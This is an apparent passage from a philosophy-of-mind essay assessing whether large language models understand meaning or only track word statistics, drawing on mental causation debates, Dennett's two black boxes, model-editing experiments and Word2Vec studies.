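Lederman and Mahowald make a similar case in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). If the wind blew sand dunes into the shape of a sentence, the shapes would mean nothing, because they wouldn't derive from anyone's use of words. But when a program has taken the word "Shakespeare" from human writing, its "Shakespeare" can inherit a reference to the poet. They extend this even to a unigram model, which picks each word according to how common it is and ignores the words before it.

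If they are right, words can have meaning without the kind of functioning that Titus describes. But Titus is asking whether the system understands, and a system can produce a word that refers to something without understanding the word. The clearest example is the unigram model, whose "Shakespeare" may refer to the poet. The model would print the name just as often if "Shakespeare" meant a kind of teapot, as long as people wrote it equally often, and nobody would say that it understands the name. An externalist can therefore accept that language models produce words that refer and still agree with Titus about what understanding requires.

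Externalism could make one part of the criterion easier to meet. If history can give a model's words their reference, it might also help give content to the model's internal states. It would still be an open question whether those contents have any effect, and an example from Chen and colleagues suggests that some could not. An AI therapist learns about a patient called Alex. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same internal state. If we say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference lies entirely in the past, so it could not affect what the system does next. This raises the wider problem of how content can cause anything.

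Not everyone accepts the externalist argument. In a well-known thought experiment, English speakers use "water" to refer to H2O, not to XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is because H2O figures in the word's history. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) replies that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to, so their argument from history to reference fails. According to Chen and colleagues, other critics think reference requires sensory and bodily contact with the world, or an intention to communicate.

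Lederman and Mahowald also raise a difficulty for the idea that a model's words only inherit their reference. If a model invents a name for something nobody has named, the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. They regard such cases as some evidence that models have representational states of their own. These cases are therefore a reason to examine a model's internals, which the argument from inherited reference had seemed to make irrelevant.

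### Consciousness as a further condition

The physicist Roger Penrose has said that in normal usage understanding requires some awareness. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote this remark to reject it in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026). They distinguish the structure of a meaning from anyone's conscious experience of it. They argue that when Évariste Galois worked out the mathematical idea of a group, he opened up a field of relations and properties that later mathematicians could discover, and that these relations do not depend on anyone's thinking about them. In their view, language models operate on meanings in this structural sense and so understand without being conscious.

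The example of groups shows at most that meanings can exist without anyone being conscious of them. A printed textbook of group theory also contains the relations that Galois revealed, but it understands nothing. On Titus's account, a system that understands groups differs from the textbook because the relations guide what the system does. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi claim that language models are sensitive to semantic structure and do not merely manipulate symbols, but Titus disputes this. They also hold that meaning leaves statistical traces in text, which one can study without reference to awareness. This is plausible, but we would expect many of the same traces if the Statistical Hypothesis were true.

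The case for requiring consciousness is strongest for understanding certain things. Chen and colleagues mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, which is not a comment on the girl's vocabulary. They also describe someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. The sight may deepen her understanding or give her a different kind. But experience could be a cause of understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate representation of love without having felt it, but once they have formed one, their understanding consists in having that representation.

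Requiring consciousness would make understanding harder to achieve, but it would not show that Titus's criterion is unnecessary. That would require arguing that conscious experience is enough for understanding even when it has no effect on thought or behaviour. The ordinary feeling of having grasped something is a poor candidate for such an experience. Students often feel that they have followed a proof but then cannot take the next step, and we conclude that they had not understood it.

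### How much has to be driven by content

Understanding can vary in depth and in how much of a system's behaviour it governs. A physicist who knows Newton's laws understands the planets more deeply than one who knows only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. The word "typically" in Titus's criterion concerns how much of the behaviour understanding governs, but the best-developed account of degrees of understanding in language models concerns depth.

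Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. Drawing on experiments inside models, they distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding: the model forms an internal representation that brings together the different ways in which one thing or property can appear. An example is a state that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under its name, under a description, in several languages and in pictures.
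- State-of-the-world understanding: the model links such representations in ways that reflect contingent facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. In some models, it also updates a representation of a changing situation, such as the position in a board game.
- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that generates them all.

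A system in a higher tier of this scheme is not necessarily closer to meeting Titus's criterion. The main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. After a long period of memorising its training examples, the network learned a general method that worked for sums it had never seen. But it handled no language except the notation for its sums, so it is little evidence of whether a chatbot is sensitive to what "Dallas" means. The two lower tiers bear more directly on Titus's question.

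Beckmann and Queloz also argue that these forms of understanding do not replace cruder methods. A single model contains memorised passages, sophisticated procedures and shortcuts based on superficial patterns, and often uses several at once. They compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, one pathway responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" by favouring sports in general, and another responds to the name by favouring basketball.

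This makes "typically drives" difficult to apply. Suppose "basketball" needs a score above 4 to beat its nearest rival, and a mechanism that uses facts about Jordan contributes 3 while one that uses common phrases contributes 2. The model needs both, so it would be misleading to say that either one alone drove the answer. If "basketball" needs only a score above 1, either mechanism would be enough alone. Because the same contributions can differ in importance to the output, there is no single natural way to say what share of the answer came from content.

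A high threshold would also be hard for people to meet, since they rely heavily on habit and rough shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz grant this, but they say people differ from models in being able to override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Even if that difference is as sharp as they suggest, it concerns how people manage their methods and doesn't supply a threshold.

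Titus hesitates to credit models with even a rudimentary "proto-understanding". People may well use word statistics as one ingredient of their own understanding, but she thinks explaining how such ingredients produce sensitivity to meaning will take ideas that nobody has yet developed. On this view, a model can use word statistics without having even a small amount of understanding.

The criterion is more workable when applied to one target at a time, as with Ann's English and her Portuguese. A model might meet it for the locations of large cities and fail it for legal reasoning, and the question of a threshold then arises within each task. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on logical arguments in which models had a mechanism that correctly handled an argument's form. Other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements could override it, so the models were less likely to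 accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Such a model resembles the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. If the sound mechanism rarely determines the answer, the model fails the criterion for that task despite having the mechanism.

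## How the meaning of an internal state can explain what a system does

Titus's criterion requires the contents of a system's states to help explain what the system does. It is hard to see how they could do so in a computer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin", it multiplies and adds numbers, and each result depends only on earlier numbers. If a pattern of activations stands for Texas, that fact is not part of the arithmetic. The same pattern would apparently lead to the same output if it stood for something else or for nothing.

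The meaning of a computer's internal states may have no effect on its output. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this worry in the late 1980s with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but only their pitch and loudness affect the glass, so nonsense sung the same way would also have shattered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) compares the soprano with a paperweight that falls into soft clay. The paperweight's shape and mass affect the impression it leaves, but its colour does not.

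The example shows only that meaning is irrelevant to the shattering. If the soprano sings "stop" and her pianist stops, the meaning of the word does seem to matter. But inside the pianist's head, we would find nerve cells responding to electrical and chemical signals, much as the glass responds to pressure waves. The puzzle therefore applies to people as well as computers.

### The exclusion argument

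Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that meaning has no causal work to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains it with Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Her arm moves because its muscles contract, and they contract because nerve cells release certain chemicals. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so something physical in Jennie is enough to make her arm move.
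2. Her desire for a peach is not identical to that physical cause.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless independent causes happen to converge on it, as when a match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.
4. Her desire and the physical cause are not independent, because the desire depends on the state of her brain.
5. So her desire does not cause her arm to move.

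Defenders of the claim about sufficient physical causes cite the conservation of energy and the success of neuroscience. The claim is even easier to accept for a computer, because engineers design a chip so that its present state and its inputs fix what it does next. People who think the desire is distinct from the physical cause usually argue that different physical states can amount to the same mental state. For example, a person and a shark may both be hungry for fish, and two language models might represent Texas with quite different patterns of activations. It would follow that the content of such a pattern never causes a model to output "Austin".

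The most doubtful premise is that one sufficient cause excludes all others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument may also apply to biology, geology and economics. If it does, a rise in interest rates can't cause a recession, because the movements of particles already cause it. This is a good reason to doubt the premise, but it doesn't explain how content contributes to anything.

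A further difficulty is that content seems to depend partly on things outside the system. In the thought experiment about water and XYZ, a person on Earth and her physical duplicate on a planet with XYZ instead of water think about different liquids. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* uses the example of someone who puts a bucket over a fire because she believes the water in it is frozen. Her duplicate would make the same movements because of a belief about XYZ, so the difference in content apparently doesn't affect how either body moves.

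### What content might explain

Jerry Fodor's answer was that formal steps can match relations of meaning. Suppose a program adds Q whenever it finds a sentence of the form "if P then Q" and another that matches P. It compares only the shapes of the sentences. But given "If Moby is a whale, Moby is a mammal" and "Moby is a whale", it produces "Moby is a mammal", which must be true if the first two sentences are. Although every step depends only on form, we can predict the program's conclusions by working out what follows from the sentences it is given.

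This explains how a machine that responds only to shapes can behave consistently with meaning, but not how meaning causes anything. In 1989 Fodor added that a property is causally relevant if there is a law on which having it is sufficient for the effect, other things being equal. There seem to be such laws about beliefs and desires, for example that people who want something and judge an action the best way to get it will usually perform that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the obvious reply that such a law may hold only because underlying physical properties cause the effect, which would make the mental property a "freeloader".

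Dretske shifted attention from a movement's triggering cause, which sets it off, to its structuring cause, which explains why the system is arranged so that a particular state produces that movement. In the old-fashioned thermostat, the bending of the metal strip triggers the heating, but an engineer connected the strip to the heating because its shape indicates the temperature. In an animal, learning can take the engineer's place. If a rat finds food whenever a tone sounds, the brain state that indicates the tone may come to control its walk to the food tray because of what that state indicates.

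A common objection is that this explains why the rat's brain is wired as it is, not why the rat makes a particular movement. On any given occasion, its nerve cells would move its legs in the same way however they had come to be connected. But the history of those connections helps explain why that brain state leads to walking at all.

A language model's training is also a history of this kind. Suppose that training strengthened the link between a certain pattern and the word "Austin". On Dretske's account, we must ask whether training did this because the pattern indicated Texas or because it indicated the kind of passage in which "Austin" tends to come next. Training scores predictions only by whether they match the text, which favours the second answer. The first could still be right if the model learned to match the text by keeping track of which US state was under discussion.

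Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory links content to success at a task. Suppose Ann uses a map to walk to the station. Her nerves and muscles explain each step, but not why the steps take her to the station. She gets there partly because the map matches the streets. If it showed a bridge that the city had demolished, her nerves and muscles would still explain each step, but she would end up at the edge of a canal. For Shea, a system's internal states have content partly because their relations to the world help explain how the system reliably achieves an outcome that evolution, learning or design has favoured.

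Shea's approach avoids much of the exclusion argument, because success depends on both what a system does and its surroundings. The arithmetic in a model is enough to produce the output "Austin", but whether that output is correct also depends on which city is the capital of Texas. The duplicates with the bucket are also less puzzling, since one ends up with melted water and the other with melted XYZ. However, the approach requires us to say what a system's task is. Contents about the text might explain a language model's success if its task is to continue text as people would, but contents about cities are better candidates if its task is to answer questions correctly.

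James Woodward's interventionism, a general account of causation, holds that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The soprano's pitch passes this test, but the meaning of her words does not. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the same approach to computers and brains. They hold that explaining an outcome involves identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They use this idea to build a formal account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation.

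A researcher can change what a pattern of activations stands for only by changing the pattern itself. Suppose a model is naming the capital of Texas. If she replaces the pattern for Texas with one for California, the output may change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If she replaces it with a different pattern that also stands for Texas, the output may stay the same. Together, these results would show that the output depends on what the pattern stands for and not on its exact activation values, though she would still have to check that the two Texas patterns did not also share some fact about word occurrence.

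A critic may reply that the content is irrelevant because the output would stay the same if we removed the content and kept the vehicle. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered a similar objection about the mind in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that this test would make the physical properties irrelevant too. Suppose Gus decides to turn on the light and flips the switch. If his brain had been in a slightly different state that was still a decision to turn on the light, he would still have flipped it. Louise Antony replied that we may not be justified in assuming this if, as Donald Davidson held, no strict laws govern the mental. In a language model, researchers can test the assumption directly by changing the vehicle while keeping the content.

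Frances Egan takes a deflationary view, on which content does not need to cause anything. She holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, and that statements about what the mechanism represents are a gloss relating this mathematics to what interests us. Suppose a mechanism in the eye detects sharp changes in brightness. We say it represents the edges of objects because, in our surroundings, these changes usually occur at edges. If they usually occurred at shadows, we would say the same mechanism represents shadows. If Egan is right, the claim that a model represents Texas could be useful and well supported, but it would not identify a further cause of the output. The same would be true of people, so her view gives no reason to treat people and models differently.

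### Dennett's two black boxes

Egan's view leaves open how much an explanation would lose if it didn't mention content. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a story in which the explanation would lose almost everything. A wire connects two boxes, A and B. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In a few billion trials, scientists find that pressing button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green light flash.

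The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends 10,000 bits to box B, in a different sequence nearly every time. Each box contains a supercomputer, and the scientists can trace how any sequence leads to its light. But they can't find anything common to all the sequences that turn on the red light. When they alter a sequence slightly, the amber light almost always flashes. They couldn't list every sequence with its light either, because there are 2^10,000 possible sequences, or about 10^3010.

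The builders, Al and Bo, then explain that each of them filled a computer with facts about the world and gave it rules for deducing more. When someone presses button *a*, box A selects a statement that is true according to its database, translates it into English and sends it in a standard code for letters. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. It lights red if the sentence is true, green if it is false, and amber if the sequence is not a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can turn on the red light by encoding "Whales don't fly", or the green light by encoding "New York is the capital of Spain".

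Some philosophers in the story object that the lights respond to a very complicated formal property. Dennett agrees that there must be such a property, but thinks that nobody could state it compactly or use it to produce new examples, whereas the semantic description is compact and can be used that way. Other philosophers complain that the red light does not quite correspond to truth, because the databases contain some errors. Dennett's builders accept the correction and say that the light depends on what is true according to box B. This fits Titus's criterion fairly well, because the explanation then appeals to the contents of the system's own states.

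The regularity also looks causal by Woodward's standard. If we replace "Whales don't fly" with "No whales fly", many of the bits change but the light should stay red. If we replace it with "Whales do fly", the light should turn green. Dennett points out that if button *a* had simply sent a low voltage and button *b* a high one, nobody would have hesitated to call the connection causal. The longer route through two databases does not make the connection less causal.

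So an explanation in terms of meaning can still be useful even when we have a complete account of a machine's formal steps. But in Dennett's story, the scientists have no useful formal alternative. Titus thinks word statistics provide one for language models, and the story cannot show that she is wrong.

In *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, the blogger jacktlab tries to extend the lesson. The smallest version of the model Llama 3 that jacktlab discusses has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15,000 billion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The model could not have memorised so much text, so it must have found patterns that compress the text. According to jacktlab, the most efficient way to predict what people write next is to model what they mean. This is plausible, but it assumes that no set of word patterns would do nearly as well, and Titus disputes that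 assumption. Also, Bo chose the facts in box B's database, but nobody specified what Llama's parameters should represent.

### A strict and a generous reading of the criterion

On a strict reading, the functioning criterion requires that the contents of a system's states, and not only their form, drive it from one state to the next. No ordinary computer could meet this requirement, and people would probably fail it too. Nerve cells respond to the physical form of signals, not to what the signals are about, such as peaches or Texas. Dennett illustrates the point by imagining that the scientists open box B and find Bo himself inside, reading the sentences and working the lights. Bo's brain is also what Dennett calls a "syntactic engine", so some hopelessly complicated formal property would explain his choices as well, even though finding him there may seem to make truth matter in a way that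 it did not before.

If the strict reading were correct, either nobody would understand anything or brains would have causal powers that physics does not describe. Some philosophers accept the second possibility, but most do not. The strict reading is also a poor way to distinguish people from language models, because the objection to the models would be that they are physical systems.

Titus therefore has good reason to prefer the generous reading, which allows formal properties to cause the transitions between states as long as those transitions respect content. However, she adopts it because it is widely accepted and does not mention the threat to human understanding. Anyone who wants to hold models to a stronger standard has to show that people meet it.

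The generous reading, by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. Even a pocket calculator's steps respect relations among numbers. A more serious problem is that word statistics and meaning agree so closely in ordinary text that a system driven by the statistics would usually respect meaning too, but only because the two are correlated. This is why Titus needs the comparison between explanations.

### Tacit knowledge in a neural network

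In 1990, Martin Davies proposed a more precise account of how a system's internal processes can follow relations of meaning. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. Davies was looking for something between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and consults it, as some older AI programs do. It merely conforms if its behaviour fits the rule, however it works inside.

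Conformity to a rule can't explain what a system does, because the same behaviour can fit several rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about the shape of the pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. He asked what makes one set of rules the real one if speakers can't state them. Davies answers that tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal causal structure that corresponds to the rule.

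Budding explains his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must represent something. Here they are sentences about landmarks and the names of cities.
- Causal systematicity: inputs with a common pattern of meaning must reach their outputs through a common mechanism. One mechanism should handle all the sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another all those about the Brandenburg Gate.
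- Syntactic structure: inputs of the same kind must share a formal property that engages the right mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the form of an internal state, not to grammar.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately would fail the condition of causal systematicity. Changing one entry would change only one answer, as in LOOK-UP's table of falling objects. If a network instead used a common mechanism to answer questions about the Eiffel Tower's location, changing that mechanism should change all of those answers.

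Davies thought that neural networks that spread each representation over many units failed the condition of syntactic structure, because the pattern for a word shifts with its context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no single feature is present whenever the input concerns coffee, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle every such input, so the network also fails the condition of causal systematicity.

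Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Similar inputs need not share an identical feature if the network places them close together in its space of vectors, because it will tend to process nearby vectors in similar ways. She thinks the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors at the start of a language model, places similar words close together in this way.

The closeness of vectors seems too weak to explain what the network does. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous European landmarks, so we would expect their vectors to be fairly close, but the network has to send them to different mechanisms, so some other feature must separate them. Titus could also accept that the vectors are close, since a map of word occurrence alone would put similar words, such as "shoe" and "boot", together.

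Davies's original condition may be easier to meet for names than Budding supposes. In a typical transformer, the embedding layer gives a token the same starting vector wherever it appears, apart from any adjustment for its position, and later layers add the effect of context. Sentences that use the name "Eiffel Tower" therefore share a formal feature. The condition is harder to meet for sentences that refer to the tower without naming it.

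Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. To find the activations that mattered most to an answer, they first corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer answered correctly, then restored the original values a few at a time until it did. This pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers work like a store of key-value pairs, in which a landmark's name (the key) retrieves information about the landmark (the value).

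They then rewrote one of these pairs so that "Eiffel Tower" would retrieve information about Rome. The change affected both the original sentence and paraphrases of it, but had little effect on unrelated facts. In another case, after an edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding concludes that the edited pair behaves like the common mechanism Davies described, and that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

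This is better evidence than correct answers alone, because changing one component altered a whole family of answers. That suggests the network does not have a separate memorised path for each sentence. Budding acknowledges, though, that some edits failed to spread to paraphrases and others affected unrelated facts. She also cites Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified by tracing. An edit can therefore succeed without showing where the model normally stores the information, which may be spread over several layers that partly duplicate each other.

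Even a perfect edit of this kind would not establish that the model meets Titus's criterion, which requires internal states with content. Davies requires the inputs and outputs to have meaning, but neither he nor Budding, who follows him on this point, requires the mechanism between them to have content of its own. The edit also acts at the last token of the name, "Tower", so the mechanism might link a name to the words that usually accompany it. Replacing the words that accompany "Eiffel Tower" with those that accompany "Berlin" could be enough to produce the remark about the Brandenburg Gate. The evidence that the mechanism concerns the tower would be stronger if the change also carried over to questions that do not contain the edited name, such as questions about "the iron landmark on the Champ de Mars".

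## The rival explanation from word statistics

Titus's verdict that language models probably lack semantic understanding depends on the Statistical Hypothesis. Her argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so statistics about where words occur correlate strongly with what the words mean.
2. Developers train language models to predict text, and a model that predicts text well is sensitive to those statistics.
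3. Sensitivity to those statistics is enough to produce the model's meaning-semblant behaviour, even without any sensitivity to meaning.
4. When a simpler explanation is enough, we should prefer it, and an explanation that appeals only to word statistics is simpler than one that also appeals to meaning.
5. So we should accept the Statistical Hypothesis.

Hardly anyone disputes that word statistics correlate with meaning. Titus's claim that the statistics are enough to explain the models' behaviour is more doubtful, and she supports it with examples rather than a proof. She says no single paper could cover every kind of behaviour, and hopes her examples are convincing enough to make her opponents produce better evidence.

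### Analogies between word vectors

To solve for *x* in the Cambodia question, Word2Vec takes the step from "Switzerland" to "Swiss" and applies it to "Cambodia". Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If "Switzerland" is (5, 1), "Swiss" is (5, 3) and "Cambodia" is (1, 1), then the step is (0, 2) and *x* is (1, 3). The answer is "Cambodian" if that word's vector is closer in direction to (1, 3) than any other candidate's.

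Titus thinks Word2Vec can complete the analogy "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to Cambodian" without anything in the system representing nationality. "Switzerland" and "Cambodia" both often follow "in" or "travelled to", while "Swiss" and "Cambodian" both often come before "government" or "border". The words around the country's name therefore differ from the words around the adjective in a similar way for both pairs. Word2Vec learns its vectors by predicting nearby words, so the vectors should reflect this similarity.

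The scores of 55 per cent for meaning and 59 per cent for grammar are for Skip-gram, the version of Word2Vec that learns by predicting the words around a given word. In 2013 the developers also tested CBOW, which learns by predicting a word from the words around it and scored 24 per cent for meaning and 64 per cent for grammar. (The Cambodia question counts as grammar. A question about meaning would be "brother is to sister as grandson is to what?") All these scores are far better than guessing from a large vocabulary. But the two versions differ greatly on meaning, even though both learn from which words occur near each other. So we can't predict how well a system will do just from knowing that it is sensitive to word statistics.

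Tal Linzen (2016) and other critics suspected that "Cambodian" might be chosen only because it is the nearest neighbour of "Cambodia". This can happen because researchers usually exclude the words in the question from the possible answers. If "Switzerland" and "Swiss" have nearly the same vector, the step between them is tiny and *x* ends up beside "Cambodia". In the example above, suppose "Swiss" is (5, 1.2), so that *x* is (1, 1.2), and "Cambodian" is (1.3, 1). The step from "Cambodia" to "Cambodian" is then (0.3, 0), at right angles to the step from "Switzerland" to "Swiss". "Cambodian" would still count as correct if no other candidate were closer to *x*. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the step and looking up the nearest neighbour of "Cambodia". Linzen's criticism helps Titus, because if the vectors don't capture the relation between a country and its adjective, there is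 less behaviour to explain.

### The Linda problem

Titus considers Sudeep Bhatia's 2017 work the most rigorous behavioural case for semantic understanding in a system of this kind. Bhatia compared word vectors with people on a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined antinuclear demonstrations. People tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because if 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 20 are feminist bank tellers.

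Bhatia averaged the vectors of the words in the description, then did the same for each possible answer. He took the system's choice to be the answer whose average vector was closest in direction to the description's. With all three kinds of word vector he tested, "feminist bank teller" was closer to the description than "bank teller" was.

The averaging explains this. Researchers measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the description could have the vector (1, 0), "feminist" (0.8, 0.6), and "bank teller", treated as a single word, (0.6, 0.8). The cosine with the description is then 0.8 for "feminist" and 0.6 for "bank teller". The average of their vectors is (0.7, 0.7), and its cosine with the description is about 0.71. So "feminist bank teller" is closer to the description than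 "bank teller" is, but not as close as "feminist" alone, which matches Bhatia's results.

Word co-occurrence also explains why "feminist" is close to the description. Texts that mention discrimination, social justice and demonstrations are more likely to contain "feminist" than "bank teller". The system does not need to represent what a feminist is, and the averaging does not reflect that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

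Bhatia also found that the vectors reproduced the human error of neglecting how common something is to begin with. They did well above chance on sets of real-world questions, and people tended to do better on the questions that the vectors got right. He suggested that similar vectors might underlie people's quick judgements. Titus replies that word co-occurrence explains these results too. Titus's explanation is convincing for the Linda problem, where we can follow every step, but she doesn't work through the real-world questions in the same way.

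People can also recognise their mistake when someone explains it to them. Word2Vec cannot use such an explanation because it has only one fixed vector for each word, whereas a chatbot can at least change its answer in response. An account of Word2Vec's error therefore does not necessarily apply to chatbots.

### Summarising an article

Summarising looks like a harder case for Titus, because a good summary keeps the meaning of a text while changing most of its words. She answers that developers train models to summarise on articles paired with summaries, so the task is still to predict text. Articles also contain many formal clues to what matters. Important terms recur, first sentences of paragraphs tend to be more general, and phrases such as "I will argue that" often come just before the main claim. A short text that tends to occur in the same contexts as a long one may also be a good substitute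 for it, and some articles closely resemble ones from training.

She adds that many of the summaries were poor, especially on rare subjects. When she asked ChatGPT to summarise part of her draft, it used the term "Statistical Outcome Models", which does not appear in her paper. But this was an early version of ChatGPT, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The formal clues could help a model pick out the important sentences, but it is less clear that they could help it restate an argument in new words without changing the conclusion. Researchers could test this by removing an article's signposts and reordering its paragraphs, provided a careful reader could still follow the argument. Much worse summaries would support Titus's account, but if the summaries stayed equally good, she would need to identify other statistics that explain them.

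### Whether the training objective determines the mechanism

Titus's interpretation of GPT-3 relies heavily on how it was trained. She thinks the most straightforward interpretation is that GPT-3 is sensitive to word statistics, only in more detail than Word2Vec, because those statistics are what bear directly on predicting the next word. But as Millière and Buckner point out, the objective determines what training rewards, not which mechanism a model acquires.

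*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that we can predict a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it developed to solve, and uses the Clark's nutcracker as an example. This bird stores thousands of seeds each year and finds them again months later. Natural selection favours birds that leave more surviving offspring, and in this species it has produced an excellent memory for places. But that memory keeps track of where the seeds are, not how many offspring the bird has. Similarly, training that rewards only predicting words might produce a mechanism that keeps track of cities and states.

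Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, also argues that inferring a purely formal system from a purely formal objective requires the further premise that formal patterns cannot give rise to meaning. He regards this premise as an empirical claim that may be false. He adds that a model could acquire semantic understanding without teaching itself semantics, provided that some of the vast number of possible parameter settings amount to such understanding and the model would benefit from reaching one of them by chance.

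These arguments show that training could produce a mechanism sensitive to meaning, but not that it has. Titus accepts the possibility but thinks there is not yet good evidence for such a mechanism. So her appeal to the training objective gives us at most an initial expectation about what is inside a model.

### The argument from limited memory

Søgaard also argues that prediction would be impossible without semantics, because a model's memory is limited. His example is "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____", a line adapted from Shakespeare. Someone who knows the sonnets can fill in "viewest" from memory. Most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need another way to guess the missing word, and Søgaard argues that this requires semantics.

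The argument rules out memorising whole texts, but Titus doesn't claim models do that. Word patterns could also help with the sonnet. "Thou" usually goes with a verb ending in "-est", and words such as "mirror" and "face" make a verb of seeing more likely. A system could use both patterns without memorising the line or knowing what a face is.

However, limited memory rules out some of the simplest statistical explanations. A model like the small version of Llama 3 could not store a separate count for every string in its training data, so it has to treat many strings alike, for example by grouping words that behave similarly. Some of these groups will probably look like categories of meaning, such as cities or verbs of seeing. This makes the Semantic Hypothesis more plausible, but it leaves open whether the model uses the groups as categories of meaning.

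Søgaard suggests that writers like Titus must accept that models grasp relations of meaning among words, though not what the words refer to. He thinks the only alternative is to say that models memorised all their inferences. But there are other options, since even a program that only counts which token follows which can write new sentences.

### The "stochastic parrots" charge

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Titus cites their paper as an earlier version of her view. Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026).

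One reply is that people also learn from statistical patterns, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing. This counts against the claim that a system that learns from patterns can't understand, but not against Titus's view. She allows that people may use word statistics as one ingredient of understanding, and denies that models have anything more.

They also argue, much as jacktlab does, that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. A model would continue a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. This is a good reason to look for that grasp, especially where the textbook sets a problem with new numbers. But a model can also predict better by learning more about how physicists write, and we can't tell from the improvement alone which has happened.

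They also reply that models have abilities developers did not specifically train. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Models also solved more problems when researchers asked them to work step by step. It is hard to explain these abilities by how often pairs of words occur together. But ordinary text contains many lists of examples and worked solutions, so predicting it well may involve continuing such patterns. Defenders of the Statistical Hypothesis would still have to specify these patterns.

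The last reply is that researchers have found structured representations inside models. If those findings hold up, they are more direct evidence of whether models meet Titus's criterion than any ability is, because the criterion concerns what causes the behaviour.

### What "simpler" measures

Titus considers the Statistical Hypothesis simpler because it involves fewer kinds of cause. Both sides already accept that models are sensitive to word statistics, and the Semantic Hypothesis adds sensitivity to meaning.

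But a model's sensitivity to meaning might explain its sensitivity to word statistics, rather than being a separate cause of what it writes. A child who can add will write "7" after "3 + 4 =" and hardly ever "8", so her answers fit the statistics of correct arithmetic books. She is sensitive to those statistics because she can add. Similarly, a model might predict "Austin" in the right places because it has a state that stands for Texas.

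Another measure of simplicity is how much one has to write down to predict what the system will do. The short formula for falling objects is simpler by this measure than a long table of observations, even though the table involves no physics. Dennett's two boxes are an extreme case, since the explanation in terms of truth takes a sentence and nobody could write down the formal one. For a language model, we can't make this comparison until someone states the two explanations in detail. "It tracks word statistics" and "it tracks meaning" are both short, but nobody could use either to predict what the model will say next.

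Simplicity is also a reason to prefer an explanation from word statistics over one from understanding only if both can account for what a model does. Titus herself says that simpler explanations proved inadequate for much animal behaviour.

### Two readings of "statistics"

Whether they can account for it depends on what counts as a statistic. On a narrow reading, word statistics are counts of words and short strings. An n-gram is a string of *n* tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a certain string in the training text:

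P(token | string) = (times the token followed the string) / (times the string occurred).

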